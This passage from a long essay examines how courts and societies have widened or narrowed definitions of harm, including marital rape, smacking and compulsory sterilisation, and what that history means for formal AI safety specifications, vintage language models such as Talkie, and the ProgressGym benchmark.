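Since *Tyrer*, the birching case, the European Court of Human Rights has read its Convention in the light of present-day conditions. Its judges assess those conditions largely by looking at the laws and practice of the member states. If the states broadly agree on an issue, the judges are more willing to hold states that depart from that agreement to it. They usually leave each government more freedom to decide when there is no such agreement, and they call this freedom the margin of appreciation.

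The doctrine has limits. In *Johnston v. Ireland* (1986), a man who could not divorce his first wife argued that the right to marry implied a right to divorce and remarry. The court rejected this argument because a changing interpretation could not create a right that the drafters had deliberately left out.

Its decisions on the death penalty are more revealing. Article 2 of the Convention protects life but expressly permits execution after a lawful sentence. In *Soering v. United Kingdom* (1989) the court would not read the ban on inhuman punishment as abolishing the death penalty, since that would have contradicted Article 2. Governments that wanted abolition could sign an extra treaty. By 2010 all but two members had signed one that banned execution even in wartime, and in *Al-Saadoon and Mufdhi v. United Kingdom* the court said this strongly indicated that the exception in Article 2 no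 longer stood. The court reached this view without any change to the article's text, but only after nearly every government had given up the executions it permitted.

### Which words stretched?

The table compares general words with express exceptions from the history of harm.

| Words | Kind | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| "Bodily harm", England, 1861 | General | Judges extended it to psychiatric illness in the 1990s |
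| "Violence", Housing Act 1996 | General | Judges extended it to psychological abuse in 2011 |
| "Degrading", European Convention, 1950 | General | Judges applied it to birching in 1978 |
| "Against the order of nature", India, 1860 | General | A colonial court extended it to oral sex in 1925 |
| Husbands' exception, India, 1860 | Express | Still in force, and Parliament widened it in 2013 |
| Husbands' exemption, New York | Express | Judges struck it down in 1984 as unconstitutional |
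| Parents' defence for mild smacking, England, 2004 | Express | Still in force |
| Death penalty, European Convention, 1950 | Express | Judges treated it as gone in 2010 |

Judges could broaden the meaning of a general word without challenging the legislature, because they could claim to be applying what it had written. They could remove an explicit exception only if they had a higher law to rely on, such as a constitution, or a near-unanimous change in what governments did. *R v R* fits this pattern because no English statute had plainly exempted husbands from rape law, whereas Indian judges face an explicit exception.

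These eight examples come from a subject chosen because opinions about it changed, so they don't establish a general rule about statutes. They do show that stretching a law's words to cover more is not always an improvement. In 1925 the Indian court widened a ban on acts that most people in Britain now consider harmless, which added to the acts wrongly counted as harmful.

### Can a formal definition stretch?

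Suppose a specification contains a learned component $g_\theta$, a neural network with weights $\theta$ that looks at a state of the world $s$ and returns 1 for harm and 0 for no harm. The drafter then adds Hale's exception, with $M = 1$ when a man has intercourse with his own wife:

$$\text{harm} = g_\theta(s) \times (1 - M).$$

A network trained on judgments from 1860 returns 0 for sex with a wife who has refused. If developers retrain it on modern judgments, it returns 1, but the exception for marriage keeps the result at $1 \times (1-1) = 0$. A list of forbidden acts can instead fix the result at 1. If $B = 1$ for sex between men and the definition is $\max(g_\theta(s), B)$, the result stays at 1 however the network is retrained. Anyone who expects people to revise their views of harm should therefore put as much as possible into the general term and write few exceptions or listed acts,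 but these are also the parts that people can most easily read and verify.

A fully defined predicate has no open texture inside its own model, because it returns an answer for every state the model contains. Open texture reappears when someone has to decide which state describes a real event. A model that records only bodily injuries, for example, can describe a woman made ill by silent phone calls only as "uninjured". If developers later add states of mind to the model, the old predicate does not cover them until someone extends it.

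A learned component with frozen weights will always give the same output for the same input. It can seem flexible because it classifies events that its makers never imagined, as judges do with a general word, but it does so by extrapolating from old examples. To change its answers as judges changed theirs, developers have to retrain it or let it consult current sources. Whoever chooses the new material then helps decide what "harm" covers, as Steyn did with "bodily harm", though Steyn had to publish his reasons and persuade his colleagues.

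### Did the husband have fair warning?

Extending a word to cover new acts can be unfair to people who relied on what it covered before. S.W., an Englishman, forced his wife to have sex in September 1990, about a year before the House of Lords abolished the marital rape exemption, and was sentenced to five years in prison. He complained under Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which forbids convicting anyone of an act that was not a crime when they committed it.

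In *S.W. v. United Kingdom* (1995), the European Court unanimously rejected his complaint. It held that judges may clarify a crime gradually, case by case, as long as the result fits the essence of the offence and people could reasonably have foreseen it. English judges had been narrowing the exemption for decades. The court added that rape is so plainly debasing that convicting him could not conflict with the purpose of Article 7.

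The claim about foresight is overstated, because English trial judges still disagreed with one another in 1990. In 2004 the Court of Appeal went much further and upheld the conviction of a man who had raped his wife in 1970, when almost any lawyer would have told him that it was not rape. The second reason is more convincing, because a man who holds his wife down knows that he is hurting her, whatever the law calls it. But it would not justify punishing someone for something harmless that judges had stretched a word to cover.

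A specification can avoid most of this unfairness. The people who maintain it can announce that a new reading applies only from a future date, which gives developers time to change their systems. Criminal judges usually can't do that, because they apply their reading to something that has already happened.

### Scalia's objection

Justice Antonin Scalia, who dissented in *Lawrence*, thought that people who welcome changing interpretations assume the changes will be improvements. In *A Matter of Interpretation* (1997) he argued that a society adopts a bill of rights because it doubts that societies always mature, "as opposed to rot". One of his examples was a defendant's right to confront the witnesses against them. In 1990 the Supreme Court allowed a child to testify in an abuse trial by closed-circuit television, without facing the defendant. Scalia thought the judges had removed a guarantee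 because it had become unfashionable.

The history of harm partly supports him. A definition that followed British opinion on gay sex would have become harsher between 1983 and 1987, and Munks escaped conviction because the meaning of a word had narrowed. But protecting a text from decay also makes its errors harder to correct. The exception for husbands in India's rape law has lasted since 1860.

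One compromise is to let a guarantee expand but never shrink. That may work for rights against the government, but it works badly for harm, because every extension of the word forbids something, as Labouchere's clause did in 1885. Neither widening nor narrowing the definition is therefore safe. The procedure for changing it can still matter. A rule requiring wide agreement, like the agreement that preceded the court's ruling on executions, would at least have prevented a mood that lasted four years from changing the definition.

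### What happens to the proof?

A proof about a word whose coverage moves no longer guarantees what it did when someone wrote it. Let $H_0$ be harm under the old reading and $H_1$ harm under the new one. A verifier has proved that $P(H_0 = 1) \le \epsilon$. All that follows for the new reading is

$$P(H_1 = 1) \le \epsilon + P(H_1 = 1 \text{ and } H_0 = 0).$$

The last term is the chance that the system does something that only the new reading counts as harm. Suppose an AI system advises parents, $\epsilon$ is 0.001, and 2% of its conversations lead to a mild smack. If the people who maintain the specification move from the English rule to the Welsh one, the bound rises from 0.001 to 0.021. The old proof is still correct, but it no longer shows that the system is safe enough.

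The usual reply is to verify the system again after each change, which the limited periods of deployment described by Dalrymple and colleagues would allow. If the world model already predicts smacks, the verifier only has to compute one more term. If the model leaves out what the change concerns, as it would have left out psychological injury in 1960, developers have to extend the model first. In either case the guarantee lasts only until the next revision, while the appeal of a fixed definition was that the guarantee would be permanent.

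Developers could instead prove the bound for a set of readings. The guarantee would then still hold if the accepted reading changed to another in the set, but the system must keep the probability of harm low under every reading in it. In 1960, a set that included both Devlin's view and Mill's would have stopped the system from introducing two gay men to each other. Someone also has to choose the set in advance, and the experts who were then finishing the Model Penal Code would probably not have included a reading that counted it as rape when a husband forced sex on the wife he lived with.

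## Were the later judgments better, or only later?

The historical test counts an old verdict as an error when a later one contradicts it. But people's views of harm can also get worse, so a verdict isn't right just because it came later. The philosopher Christoph Lumer defines moral progress, in the broad sense, as a development towards a morally better state. Musschenga and Meynen (2017) add that the better state must have causal links to the earlier one. For example, an architect who changes a plan at random and happens to end up with a better house has not made progress in designing it.

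Judgments about harm can also be right by luck. In 1921 the House of Lords kept sex between women legal, partly because peers feared that banning it would give women the idea. Most people in Britain would now agree with the result.

### Four reasons to prefer a later view

A change in what counts as harm is easiest to defend when it follows from better knowledge of the facts. A Victorian father who caned his son to improve the boy's character would have to admit he had been wrong by his own standards if he accepted the modern studies of frequent or harsh punishment. The evidence against an occasional mild slap is much weaker, so anyone who counts that as harm needs another reason.

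People can also become more consistent in applying a principle they already hold. The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams argued in *The Idea of Moral Progress* (1999) that people make progress in their moral beliefs by understanding their existing concepts more deeply. On her view progress is local, as Project Animal Freedom's *Moral Progress* explains. We can tell that people understand one concept better without knowing where morality as a whole should end up. Her claim is therefore more modest than theories in which history has a goal of its own, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress* calls teleological.

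Rape in marriage fits her account well. Lord Emslie didn't need a new moral idea to reject the husband's exemption in 1989, because it already contradicted the accepted view that a wife does not consent to assault. But consistency alone doesn't show which belief to give up, since a judge could also have removed the contradiction by letting husbands beat their wives as well.

In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell put more weight on inclusion, in which people start to count the interests of those they used to ignore. They treat inclusion as one of several kinds of moral progress and do not try to reduce them all to one. They also accept what they call proper demoralisation, in which people stop condemning something that was never wrong. The change in how people judged same-sex relationships seems to involve both. Bentham had counted the pleasure of the two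 men and the misery of punishment, while most of his contemporaries ignored them.

Buchanan and Powell (2016), in *Toward a Naturalistic Theory of Moral Progress*, also explain why inclusion can reverse. They think people develop a narrower morality when they detect signs of threat from outsiders. British opinion on gay sex fits this, since it hardened during the alarm about AIDS, and the theory also allows for the new bans of recent years. But "include more" is an incomplete instruction, because opponents of abortion say they are including embryos, and their critics do not regard that as progress.

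Elizabeth Anderson, who has studied how Britain came to abolish slavery, assesses moral views by how people reached them. She argues that power distorts moral judgment, because people who gain from a practice find it easy to think it harmless and seldom have to answer those it hurts. That bias weakens when the injured can protest and others must reply. A view that has survived their objections therefore deserves more trust, even without an independent list of moral truths to check it against.

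Psychological abuse is a good example. Evan Stark, an American sociologist who helped run an early women's refuge, reported that many abused women did not consider the violence the worst part. His book *Coercive Control* (2007) described the surveillance, isolation and petty rules they lived under, and British campaigners used his work to press for the offence that Parliament created in 2015. By contrast, the housing officers who turned Mrs Yemshaw away listened to her account but used a definition of violence that made most of it irrelevant.

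Philip Kitcher also starts from complaints. Roughly, he counts a change as progress if it solves a problem that people would recognise in a well-informed discussion where everyone affected took part and tried to find an outcome the others could live with. The acceptance of same-sex love is one of his main examples. But nobody can hold the full discussion, so each side in a dispute can imagine that it would have won.

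### What relativists and sceptics reply

A relativist can answer that these are modern reasons. Many Victorian judges would have seen wives prosecuting their husbands as a sign of social decline. Every period looks good when judged by its own standards, and using our standards for all of them ranks ours highest. As *Vindicating Moral Progress* (Blog of the APA, 2021) points out, even a reader who grants that moral standards exist still has to say which ones to use.

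This reply is weak against the change on caning, because a punishment that does a son no good fails by the Victorian father's own aims. It is also fairly weak against the change on marital rape, since Lord Emslie started from a premise about assault that his opponents shared. It is stronger against inclusion and testimony. Someone who thought a husband should speak for his wife would not have accepted that her complaint deserved a separate hearing. But Lucy Stone and John Stuart Mill were Victorians too, so "the standards of 1860" were the standards of only some people in 1860, and a relativist has to explain why their standards should count as the period's.

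Sceptics doubt that we could ever recognise a better view, and some deny that one exists. In *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) accept that talk of moral error makes no sense on certain theories of ethics. They are more interested in what designers of technology should do when a whole society is in error, and they point to Buchanan's work on which institutions and social practices make such errors less likely.

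Other sceptics look at what caused the changes. As more married women earned wages, more of them could leave violent husbands, and judges found it harder to treat marriage as permanent consent to sex. This may have mattered more than argument did. If so, people reached the modern view more by luck than by reasoning, though it would still be better than the old one.

### Changes that went wrong

A more practical objection to relying on the usual four cases is that writers pick them because today's readers approve of the change. Even if only half of all changes in judgments about harm had been improvements, a list chosen this way would consist almost entirely of improvements.

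The Criminal Law Amendment Act of 1885 raised the age of consent and banned "gross indecency" between men. Hardly anyone in Britain would now undo the increase or bring back the ban. A less selective sample of changes might be similarly mixed.

Compulsory sterilisation is a much worse example. Indiana passed the first law requiring it in 1907. Supporters, including many doctors and social reformers, believed that "feeblemindedness" was hereditary and led to crime and poverty. They said sterilisation would prevent harm to the public and to children who would otherwise be born into misery.

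Virginia passed a similar law in 1924, and officials chose a young woman named Carrie Buck to test it in court. Her foster parents had sent her to a state institution after she became pregnant; she later said that their nephew had raped her. Her mother already lived there. A social worker looked at Buck's baby, who was about seven months old, and testified that there was something "not quite normal" about the child. Buck's lawyer had once helped govern the institution and called no witnesses.

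In *Buck v. Bell* (1927) the US Supreme Court upheld Virginia's sterilisation law by eight votes to one. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that it was better to prevent the unfit from having children than to wait and execute their offspring for crime. He argued that the principle behind compulsory vaccination also covered cutting the Fallopian tubes, and added, "Three generations of imbeciles are enough." Surgeons sterilised Buck that October. Her daughter made her school's honour roll before dying of an illness at eight. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under such laws. Virginia repealed its law in 1974, but the Supreme Court has never formally overruled *Buck*.

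A definition of harm frozen in 1906 would probably have protected Buck. That year the Supreme Court of Illinois upheld damages against a surgeon who had removed an epileptic woman's uterus without her consent. Doctors in Virginia cut into Buck, a healthy woman who had not freely agreed to it, and by 1906 standards that was an injury. A system verified against those standards would have refused to schedule the surgery. But the definition might have allowed the operation if its drafter had included an exception for guardians' consent or a rule that added up harms to future generations. The drafter would also very likely have copied Hale's rule on marriage, so the definition would not have protected Buck from a husband who raped her.

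The second case is the British alarm over satanic abuse. During the 1980s some therapists and social workers in North America came to believe that organised groups were abusing children in satanic rituals, and the belief spread to Britain. On 27 February 1991, police and social workers took nine children from their homes on the Scottish island of South Ronaldsay, in Orkney, after children from another family had described ritual abuse in repeated interviews. The nine denied that anything had happened. Five weeks later a judge threw out the case and they went home. The anthropologist Jean La Fontaine then studied 84 alleged cases of ritual abuse in England and Wales for the government. She reported in 1994 that she had found no evidence of satanic abuse in any of them. In three she found evidence that abusers had used some ritual to get sexual access to children.

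Freezing the definition in 1979 would have made no difference on South Ronaldsay. Everyone agreed that sexual abuse harms children, and the mistake was about whether it had happened. Suppose, with invented numbers, that taking a child from her home harms her by 0.1 and leaving her with abusers harms her by 0.6. A system that minimised expected harm would remove her whenever the probability of abuse was above 0.1 / 0.6, or about 17%. If its world model gave weak evidence of abuse too much weight, it would have taken the children too.

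These two cases are useful for checking the four reasons for thinking a later view is better.

| Change | Better facts? | Consistent with principles already held? | Includes people left out before? | Rests on testimony from those affected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rape in marriage becomes a crime | Minor role in England | Yes | Yes, wives | Yes |
| Psychological abuse counts as harm | Partly | Partly | Yes, mostly women | Yes |
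| Hitting children counts as harm | Yes, if harsh; disputed, if mild | Disputed | Yes, children | Mixed |
| Same-sex relationships stop counting as harm | Yes | Yes | Yes, gay people | Yes |
| Compulsory sterilisation, 1907 onwards | Supporters thought so, wrongly | Holmes thought so | No | No |
| Satanic abuse alarm | No | Yes | Yes, children | Adults thought so |

Holmes could claim that both science and consistency supported his decision. The social workers in Orkney could claim that they were listening to children, though they believed those who reported abuse and discounted those who denied it. So none of the four reasons is enough alone, and people can sincerely believe that a reason applies when it doesn't. Of the four changes, those on marital rape and same-sex relationships have the best support. The case for counting a mild slap as harm is the least secure, and depends mostly on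 whether children should have the same protection as adults.

### Has the idea of harm simply spread?

Nick Haslam, the psychologist who coined "concept creep" in 2016, argues that psychologists' concepts of harm have been widening for decades, in two directions. His explanation for the later judgments does not assume that anyone has learned anything. *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* (Haslam, Tse and De Deyne, 2021) illustrates both directions with bullying. In the 1970s the word meant repeated, deliberate aggression by a child against a weaker child. It then spread horizontally, to new kinds of cases such as bullying in offices and online, and vertically, to milder cases such as unrepeated or unintended acts.

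The widening of "violence" in *Yemshaw* seems to be horizontal concept creep, in which a concept extends to new kinds of conduct. The move from banning canes to banning smacks seems to be vertical creep, which extends a concept to milder conduct. Concept creep cannot explain the change on same-sex relationships, because there the concept of harm shrank.

Researchers have tested the idea on large collections of text. To measure horizontal creep, they turn the words around each use of a term into a vector, a list of numbers that represents their meaning. They then compare the uses with one another. If $v_1, \dots, v_n$ are the vectors for $n$ sampled sentences from one decade, the average similarity is

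$$\bar{c} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(v_i, v_j),$$

and a lower $\bar{c}$ means that people use the term in more varied contexts.

In *Evaluation of Semantic Change of Harm-Related Concepts in Psychology*, Vylomova, Murphy and Haslam (2019) applied such a measure to 871,340 abstracts from psychology journals. "Addiction", "bullying" and "harassment" had broadened since the 1990s, "trauma" had barely changed, and "prejudice" had narrowed somewhat. In *Semantic changes in harm-related concepts in English*, Vylomova and Haslam (2021) added American books, newspapers and broadcasts from 1970 to 2017. The same three words broadened, and the changes were clearer in psychology than in general English. They claim in the abstract that most of the concepts became "broader and milder", but in the conclusion they are more cautious and describe "trauma" and "prejudice" as relatively static.

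It is also unclear whether this broadening is specific to harm-related words. Vylomova and colleagues pointed out that researchers still had to check whether other words were broadening in the same way.

The evidence for vertical creep is weaker. Researchers measure it by using volunteers' ratings to score how unpleasant and intense the five words on either side of a term are. An early study found that "trauma" had come to appear among milder words in psychology abstracts. Xiao, Baes and colleagues (2023), in *Have the concepts of ‘anxiety’ and ‘depression’ been normalized or pathologized?*, predicted the same for those two words, but both had come to appear among harsher words, in psychology and in general American English. "Anxiety", for instance, increasingly appeared near "disorder" and "symptom".

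A separate team, Pisl, Bucur and Podina (2025), checked this in *Revisiting the Semantic Severity of Anxiety and Depression*, using the opening paragraphs of 4.7 million *New York Times* articles from 1970 to 2023. The severity of "depression" rose, while "anxiety" and "trauma" showed no significant change. After the team adjusted for how much each article was about mental health, the trend for "depression" disappeared. The newspaper had apparently printed more about depression as an illness, relative to other kinds such as economic depression.

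Psychiatric diagnosis offers a more direct test. Haslam and colleagues describe a meta-analysis of studies in which clinicians diagnosed the same people under successive editions of the American psychiatric manual, from 1980 to 2013. The meta-analysis found no general loosening of the diagnostic criteria, although those for some conditions, including autism and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, had clearly widened.

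Some words for harm have spread to new kinds of cases, but there is little sign of a general shift towards milder cases. The text studies measure which words appear together, which is only indirect evidence of what people would count as harm.

Haslam thinks widening a concept of harm has mixed effects. It can bring help to people who were ignored. Haslam and colleagues cite a study in which people with broader ideas of mental illness were more willing to seek treatment. The review *Investigating the role of drama-based strategies in addressing psychological trauma* adopts a broad definition of trauma because the official one would leave out many people with difficult childhoods. But critics fear that wide concepts trivialise severe harm, make people feel fragile and lead doctors to overtreat ordinary distress. *A critical review of the evolution and interrelation of traumatic stress disorders*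 finds the attempts to broaden trauma diagnoses justifiable but not yet validated on a large scale.

*Development and validation of the Harm Concept Breadth Scale* reports that people on the political left tend to see the broadening of harm as greater care for others, while people on the right tend to see it as over-sensitivity. Haslam suspected that a liberal moral agenda was behind it. *Do Concepts Creep to the Left and the Right?* challenges his choice of examples. Its survey covered topics that matter more to conservatives, such as terrorism and sexual deviance, and found a broadly similar pattern, with some exceptions.

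A widening definition of harm may not reflect moral insight. David Levari and colleagues (2018) showed people a long series of dots and asked which were blue. As blue dots became rarer, people began to call purple ones blue. Their judgments of threatening faces and unethical research proposals widened in the same way. A society that had reduced serious violence might therefore start to count milder acts as violence without learning anything new about them. The new judgments could still be right, since a mild injury is still an injury, but this possibility is a reason to ask for an argument for them and not rely on the trend alone.

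### What the cases show without a theory of progress

The four cases show a risk in freezing a definition of harm, even to a reader who rejects every account of moral progress. English courts in 1960 and 1991 gave opposite answers about the same act, a husband forcing sex on a wife who lived with him and had refused. If the question has a right answer, one of those courts was wrong, and the reader doesn't need to know which one to see that freezing its definition would have made the mistake permanent.

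If the question has no right answer, neither court made a mistake. But a freeze in 1960 would have left people in 1991 with a rule that most of them rejected and could not change. A relativist has no obvious reason to let the people of 1960 decide for everyone who came later.

Scalia's worry that societies can also rot is a reason to freeze the rules at the right moment, but sterilisation shows how hard that moment is to choose. Virginia had no sterilisation law in 1923, adopted one in 1924 and repealed it in 1974. A freeze in 1923 would have spared Carrie Buck, while a freeze in 1927 would have kept the operations legal after 1974. A drafter who relied on the Supreme Court in 1927 to judge which rule prevented more harm would have chosen the wrong one, because eight of the nine judges upheld the sterilisation law.

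## What do language models trained only on old text say about harm?

In 2026 Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released Talkie, a language model trained only on English text published before 1930. Researchers call this a vintage language model. It offers a new way to run the historical test, because anyone can ask it about cases that the writers of old statutes and essays didn't take up. Its weights are also fixed, so it is a rough example of a definition of harm frozen in about 1930.

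### How researchers build a vintage model

Talkie has 13 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Its developers trained it from scratch on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law. Nearly all of this material was originally printed, so software had to convert scanned pages into text. The developers used conventional character recognition because modern AI tools can insert present-day facts into an old page, as *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) explains.

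In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller model, TypewriterLM, on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. Almost 98% of the text came from books in Harvard's library. The team removed library stamps, catalogue numbers, web addresses and editorial notes. Developers usually teach a model to answer questions by training it on sample answers from living people or modern AI systems. The team instead took each sample answer from an old document, and rejected it if it used words missing from the source passage, apart from common ones such as "the". Claude, a modern model, still wrote many of the matching questions, and people checked them.

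To see whether a cutoff has held, Luo and colleagues give a model descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 and measure how improbable it finds each one:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{-\log_2 P(\text{description})}{\text{length in bytes}}.$$

Vintage models assign lower probabilities to events after their cutoffs, while a modern model's probabilities stay fairly flat. But vintage models still contain some later knowledge. Luo and colleagues report that Talkie, one of these models, can name the American president of 1936.

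Old text can also be badly misdated. In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) set out to train a classical Chinese model on works written before 1840, but the digital collections give no publication dates. Liu first dated each book by the first dynasty named in its opening lines. This put the works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the Liang dynasty of the sixth century. Most of the resulting collection stopped at 1644, yet it contained twentieth-century material. Liu fixed most of these problems, but one medical classic still contained 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor. The corrected model also assigns gradually lower probabilities to events from the 1820s on, because the court chronicles in its training text end in 1820. Anyone who freezes a definition of harm by training a model on old text may therefore get a definition from a different period than the one they intended.

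### Can a modern model just pretend?

Telling a modern model to answer as if it were 1930 would be much cheaper than training one only on old text, but Yakura and colleagues cite research showing that such an instruction does not reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is linked to the question only by cause and effect. A modern model playing a doctor of 1930 might give advice shaped by a later study of smacking without mentioning the study.

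In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) asked GPT-4o to continue passages from books published between 1905 and 1914. A program trained to date prose most often placed the continuations in the twenty-first century, and showing GPT-4o twenty examples did not help. Training a smaller modern model further on about 200 old passages, at a cost of $29.50, worked better. Experts asked to pick the authentic passage out of four chose it 56% of the time and that model's imitation 30% of the time. Even people with doctorates who had studied the period found it hard to say which attitudes were plausible for 1914.

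Newer models are far better at this. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) contains 866 questions based on 187 texts published between 1831 and 1930. Many specify a point of view as well as a date. One question is how important the British official Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India, answered as an Indian nationalist historian would have in 1922. The historian thought Indians had started Western education before Macaulay arrived, so the answer in an 1882 colonial government report, which credited Macaulay, is wrong. Anyone running the historical test also has to choose whose view to encode.

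The table gives some of the scores for freely written answers. On the scale for writing in character, authentic passages average 90.

| Model | Filling gaps in old texts | Writing in character | Knowledge and inference | Average error in apparent date, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, conversational version | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 | 12.6 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 | 79.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 89.9 | 68.0 | 93.1 | −1.9 |
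| GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 | 4.0 |

GPT-6 Astra, whose training data includes a century of later text, writes more convincingly as someone from the past than Talkie does. Talkie does better when models are scored on the probability they give to authentic answers compared with decoys. On the writing questions, Talkie's basic version ranked an authentic answer first 24.9% of the time, compared with 13.6% for a model of the same design trained on the modern web. Both figures are low, but the comparison is useful because the two models differ mainly in their training data.

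Underwood and colleagues find that modern models still overdo whatever now seems strange about the past, with too many "thees" and "thous" and women who are too pious. A caricature of a Victorian would probably approve of every beating and never sound like reformers such as Mill or Lucy Stone. A historical test that relied on it would exaggerate how many harms people at the time failed to recognize.

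### Twelve questions for Talkie

Yakura and colleagues put moral questions to Talkie and to GPT-5.5, a modern OpenAI model. They rewrote old survey questions as unfinished sentences, which each model completed with a verdict and a reason. For example, a 1936 poll asked whether people approved of a married woman earning money if her husband could support her. The rewritten version began "A married woman taking a paying job" and stopped just before the verdict.

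The twelve subjects were:

- married women's paid work, and women in high political office
- contraception, abortion and euthanasia
- sex before marriage, and marriage between people of different races
- same-sex relations, and the employment of an openly homosexual teacher
- the physical discipline of children
- the death penalty, and police permits for buying guns

The two models gave opposite answers on ten of the twelve. Talkie's reference answer was that striking or spanking a child who misbehaves is "justifiable, because it prevents him from doing worse". It also answered that marriage between people of different races is "unsuccessful", because "differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage".

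Both reasons are claims about consequences, so in the formal definition of harm they would belong in the world model, where better evidence could correct them. Hopley's contemporaries also defended caning by its consequences, claiming that it improved the boy. But Talkie's argument for the death penalty was that no punishment is too severe for a crime as dreadful as murder, and no study of deterrence could refute that.

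The researchers used these answers in an experiment on 240 adults in Britain and the United States. Each person talked to either Talkie or GPT-5.5 and tried to predict its answers to four of the items. Participants also rated, on a seven-point scale, how much people a century ago valued kindness and honesty. The rating fell from 5.49 to 4.66 among those who talked to Talkie, but only from 5.54 to 5.39 among those who talked to GPT-5.5. The experiment measured what people today think of the past a few minutes after one conversation, not what anyone counts as harm.

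### How far to trust the answers

A single quoted answer makes Talkie look more definite than it is. Yakura and colleagues sampled each item 25 times and describe the answers on physical discipline and euthanasia as two-sided, so approval of spanking was not Talkie's only answer. If a model had a 50% chance of approving of something, chance alone would produce a split of 15 to 10 or wider in about 42% of sets of 25 samples. A harm predicate built on such a model would need a rule for close splits, and whoever wrote that rule would be deciding the moral question.

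The model's reasons deserve even less weight, because they almost never repeated from one sample to the next. The researchers picked one reason per item and did not edit it. They preferred reasons that matched the model's most common verdict and that a participant today could understand and might guess. This selection suits a guessing game, but it probably favours the attitudes people already expect from 1930.

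GPT-5.5's results in the comparison are partly artificial too. In 94 of 300 samples, its answer assessed the question itself without taking a position, so the researchers made it choose one of two sides. Its answers are also a poor measure of present opinion. For example, a blanket condemnation of spanking would conflict with the views of about two in three Americans in 2018.

The figure of ten out of twelve doesn't measure how much moral judgment has changed overall, because the researchers chose contested subjects. To choose the General Social Survey items, they first ranked questions by how much opinion had changed since the earliest survey. The four main cases in the history of harm have the same selection bias.

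The cutoff also doesn't explain the whole difference, because GPT-5.5 is much larger than Talkie and its developers trained it differently. Yakura and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest repeating the comparison with the model that has the same design as Talkie but was trained on the modern web.

They also checked Talkie against the polls. On five of the eight Gallup items, its verdict matched the majority in the earliest poll. Coin tosses would match five or more about 36% of the time, so this is weak support. Gallup's archive starts in 1935, and some of the polls date from the 1960s, decades after Talkie's cutoff.

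Surviving print does not represent public opinion, and there are no polls from before 1935 to fill the gap. The people who wrote, published and had their work preserved were mostly educated and well connected. Children whose fathers beat them, for example, left few books. Obscenity laws, like the one that sent Moses Harman to prison, also kept some testimony out of print. Bentham's defence of sex between men was first published in 1978, so a model trained only on text published before 1930 cannot have learned from it.

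Talkie also mixes decades, because its training text includes books from long before 1930. *Chronologic* reports that it tends to sound too modern when prompted to write as someone from a given year in the nineteenth century. Its answer about a wife's duties may draw on both a sermon from 1850 and a newspaper from 1929, and so may combine views that no one person held.

The largest limitation here is that each sentence elicits a moral verdict rather than a judgment about harm. People can condemn an act without thinking that it harms anyone, as the judge James Fitzjames Stephen was ready to do in his argument against Mill. The reason given after the verdict sometimes shows whether the objection is about harm, but someone drafting a definition of harm would have to ask about it directly.

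### Rape in marriage and psychological abuse

None of the twelve items concerns rape in marriage or psychological abuse. Yakura and colleagues took their items from existing surveys, so they could not cover harms that pollsters had never asked about. Someone drafting a list of injuries in 1960 would have had the same problem.

A new test would need careful wording. When the researchers first asked about abortion using "For a woman to end a pregnancy is", Talkie completed the sentence as if it were about childbirth, so they had to add "deliberately". A sentence about a husband who rapes his wife could fail in a similar way, because under the legal definition of 1930 a husband could not rape his wife. A safer prompt would state the facts, for example "For a husband to hold his wife down and have relations with her after she has refused is".

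Talkie's training text includes case law, which generally followed Hale, but also novels and newspapers, whose writers may have been more sympathetic to the wife. It is hard to guess which view the model's answers would reflect. A tester could ask it to answer as a judge, then as a doctor, then as a women's rights campaigner, much as *Chronologic* specifies a point of view. If all three answers were the same, that would be a reason to distrust the model, because people at the time disagreed.

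Psychological abuse would be harder to test because it is a pattern of behaviour. A tester could describe a man who never hits his wife but keeps all the money and forbids her to see her friends. Talkie's answer might well describe him as cruel. But a court in 1930 could have found him cruel without finding bodily harm, so the tester would have to ask separately whether he had injured her.

### Learning from nine centuries of change

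In an earlier project, *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used old text to try to teach AI systems how moral views develop, so that the systems could keep up with changes or even anticipate them. They worry that AI systems trained on today's preferences will reinforce those preferences in their users. This could lead to value lock-in, where one set of values becomes very hard or impossible to change.

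The team collected texts dating from 1221 to 2022 and made two models for each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first, eighteen in all. They trained Llama 3, a modern model, further on each century's texts, so the resulting models kept later knowledge and are not vintage models. Another modern model had also cleaned the texts and put older English into modern English.

Each century's model stands in for the people of its time. A questionnaire turns its values into a list of 19 numbers, and the similarity between two lists is 1 if they point in the same direction. Qiu and colleagues set three tasks:

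- In PG-Follow, an AI system receives each century's preferences in turn and has to match them.
- In PG-Predict, it receives the same information but scores more for resembling later centuries.
- In PG-Coevolve, the system's answers also influence the simulated people, and the score depends on how close those people come to later values.

The simplest method retrains the system on each new century's preferences. Two others extrapolate, one along a straight line and one along a curve. Let $\omega_n$ be +1 if the people of century $n$ prefer an answer that approves of caning, and −1 if they prefer one that condemns it. The straight line gives

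$$\tilde\omega_{n+1} = 2\omega_n - \omega_{n-1}.$$

If the nineteenth century scores +1 and the twentieth −1, the forecast for the twenty-first is −3. The method then includes the condemning answer three times in the training data. The table shows each method's best score.

| Task | Full score | Retraining only | Straight line | Curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PG-Follow | 8 | 7.0 | 6.9 | 6.8 |
| PG-Predict | 45 | 31.7 | 31.3 | 30.1 |
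| PG-Coevolve | 45 | 38.6 | 36.5 | 39.0 |

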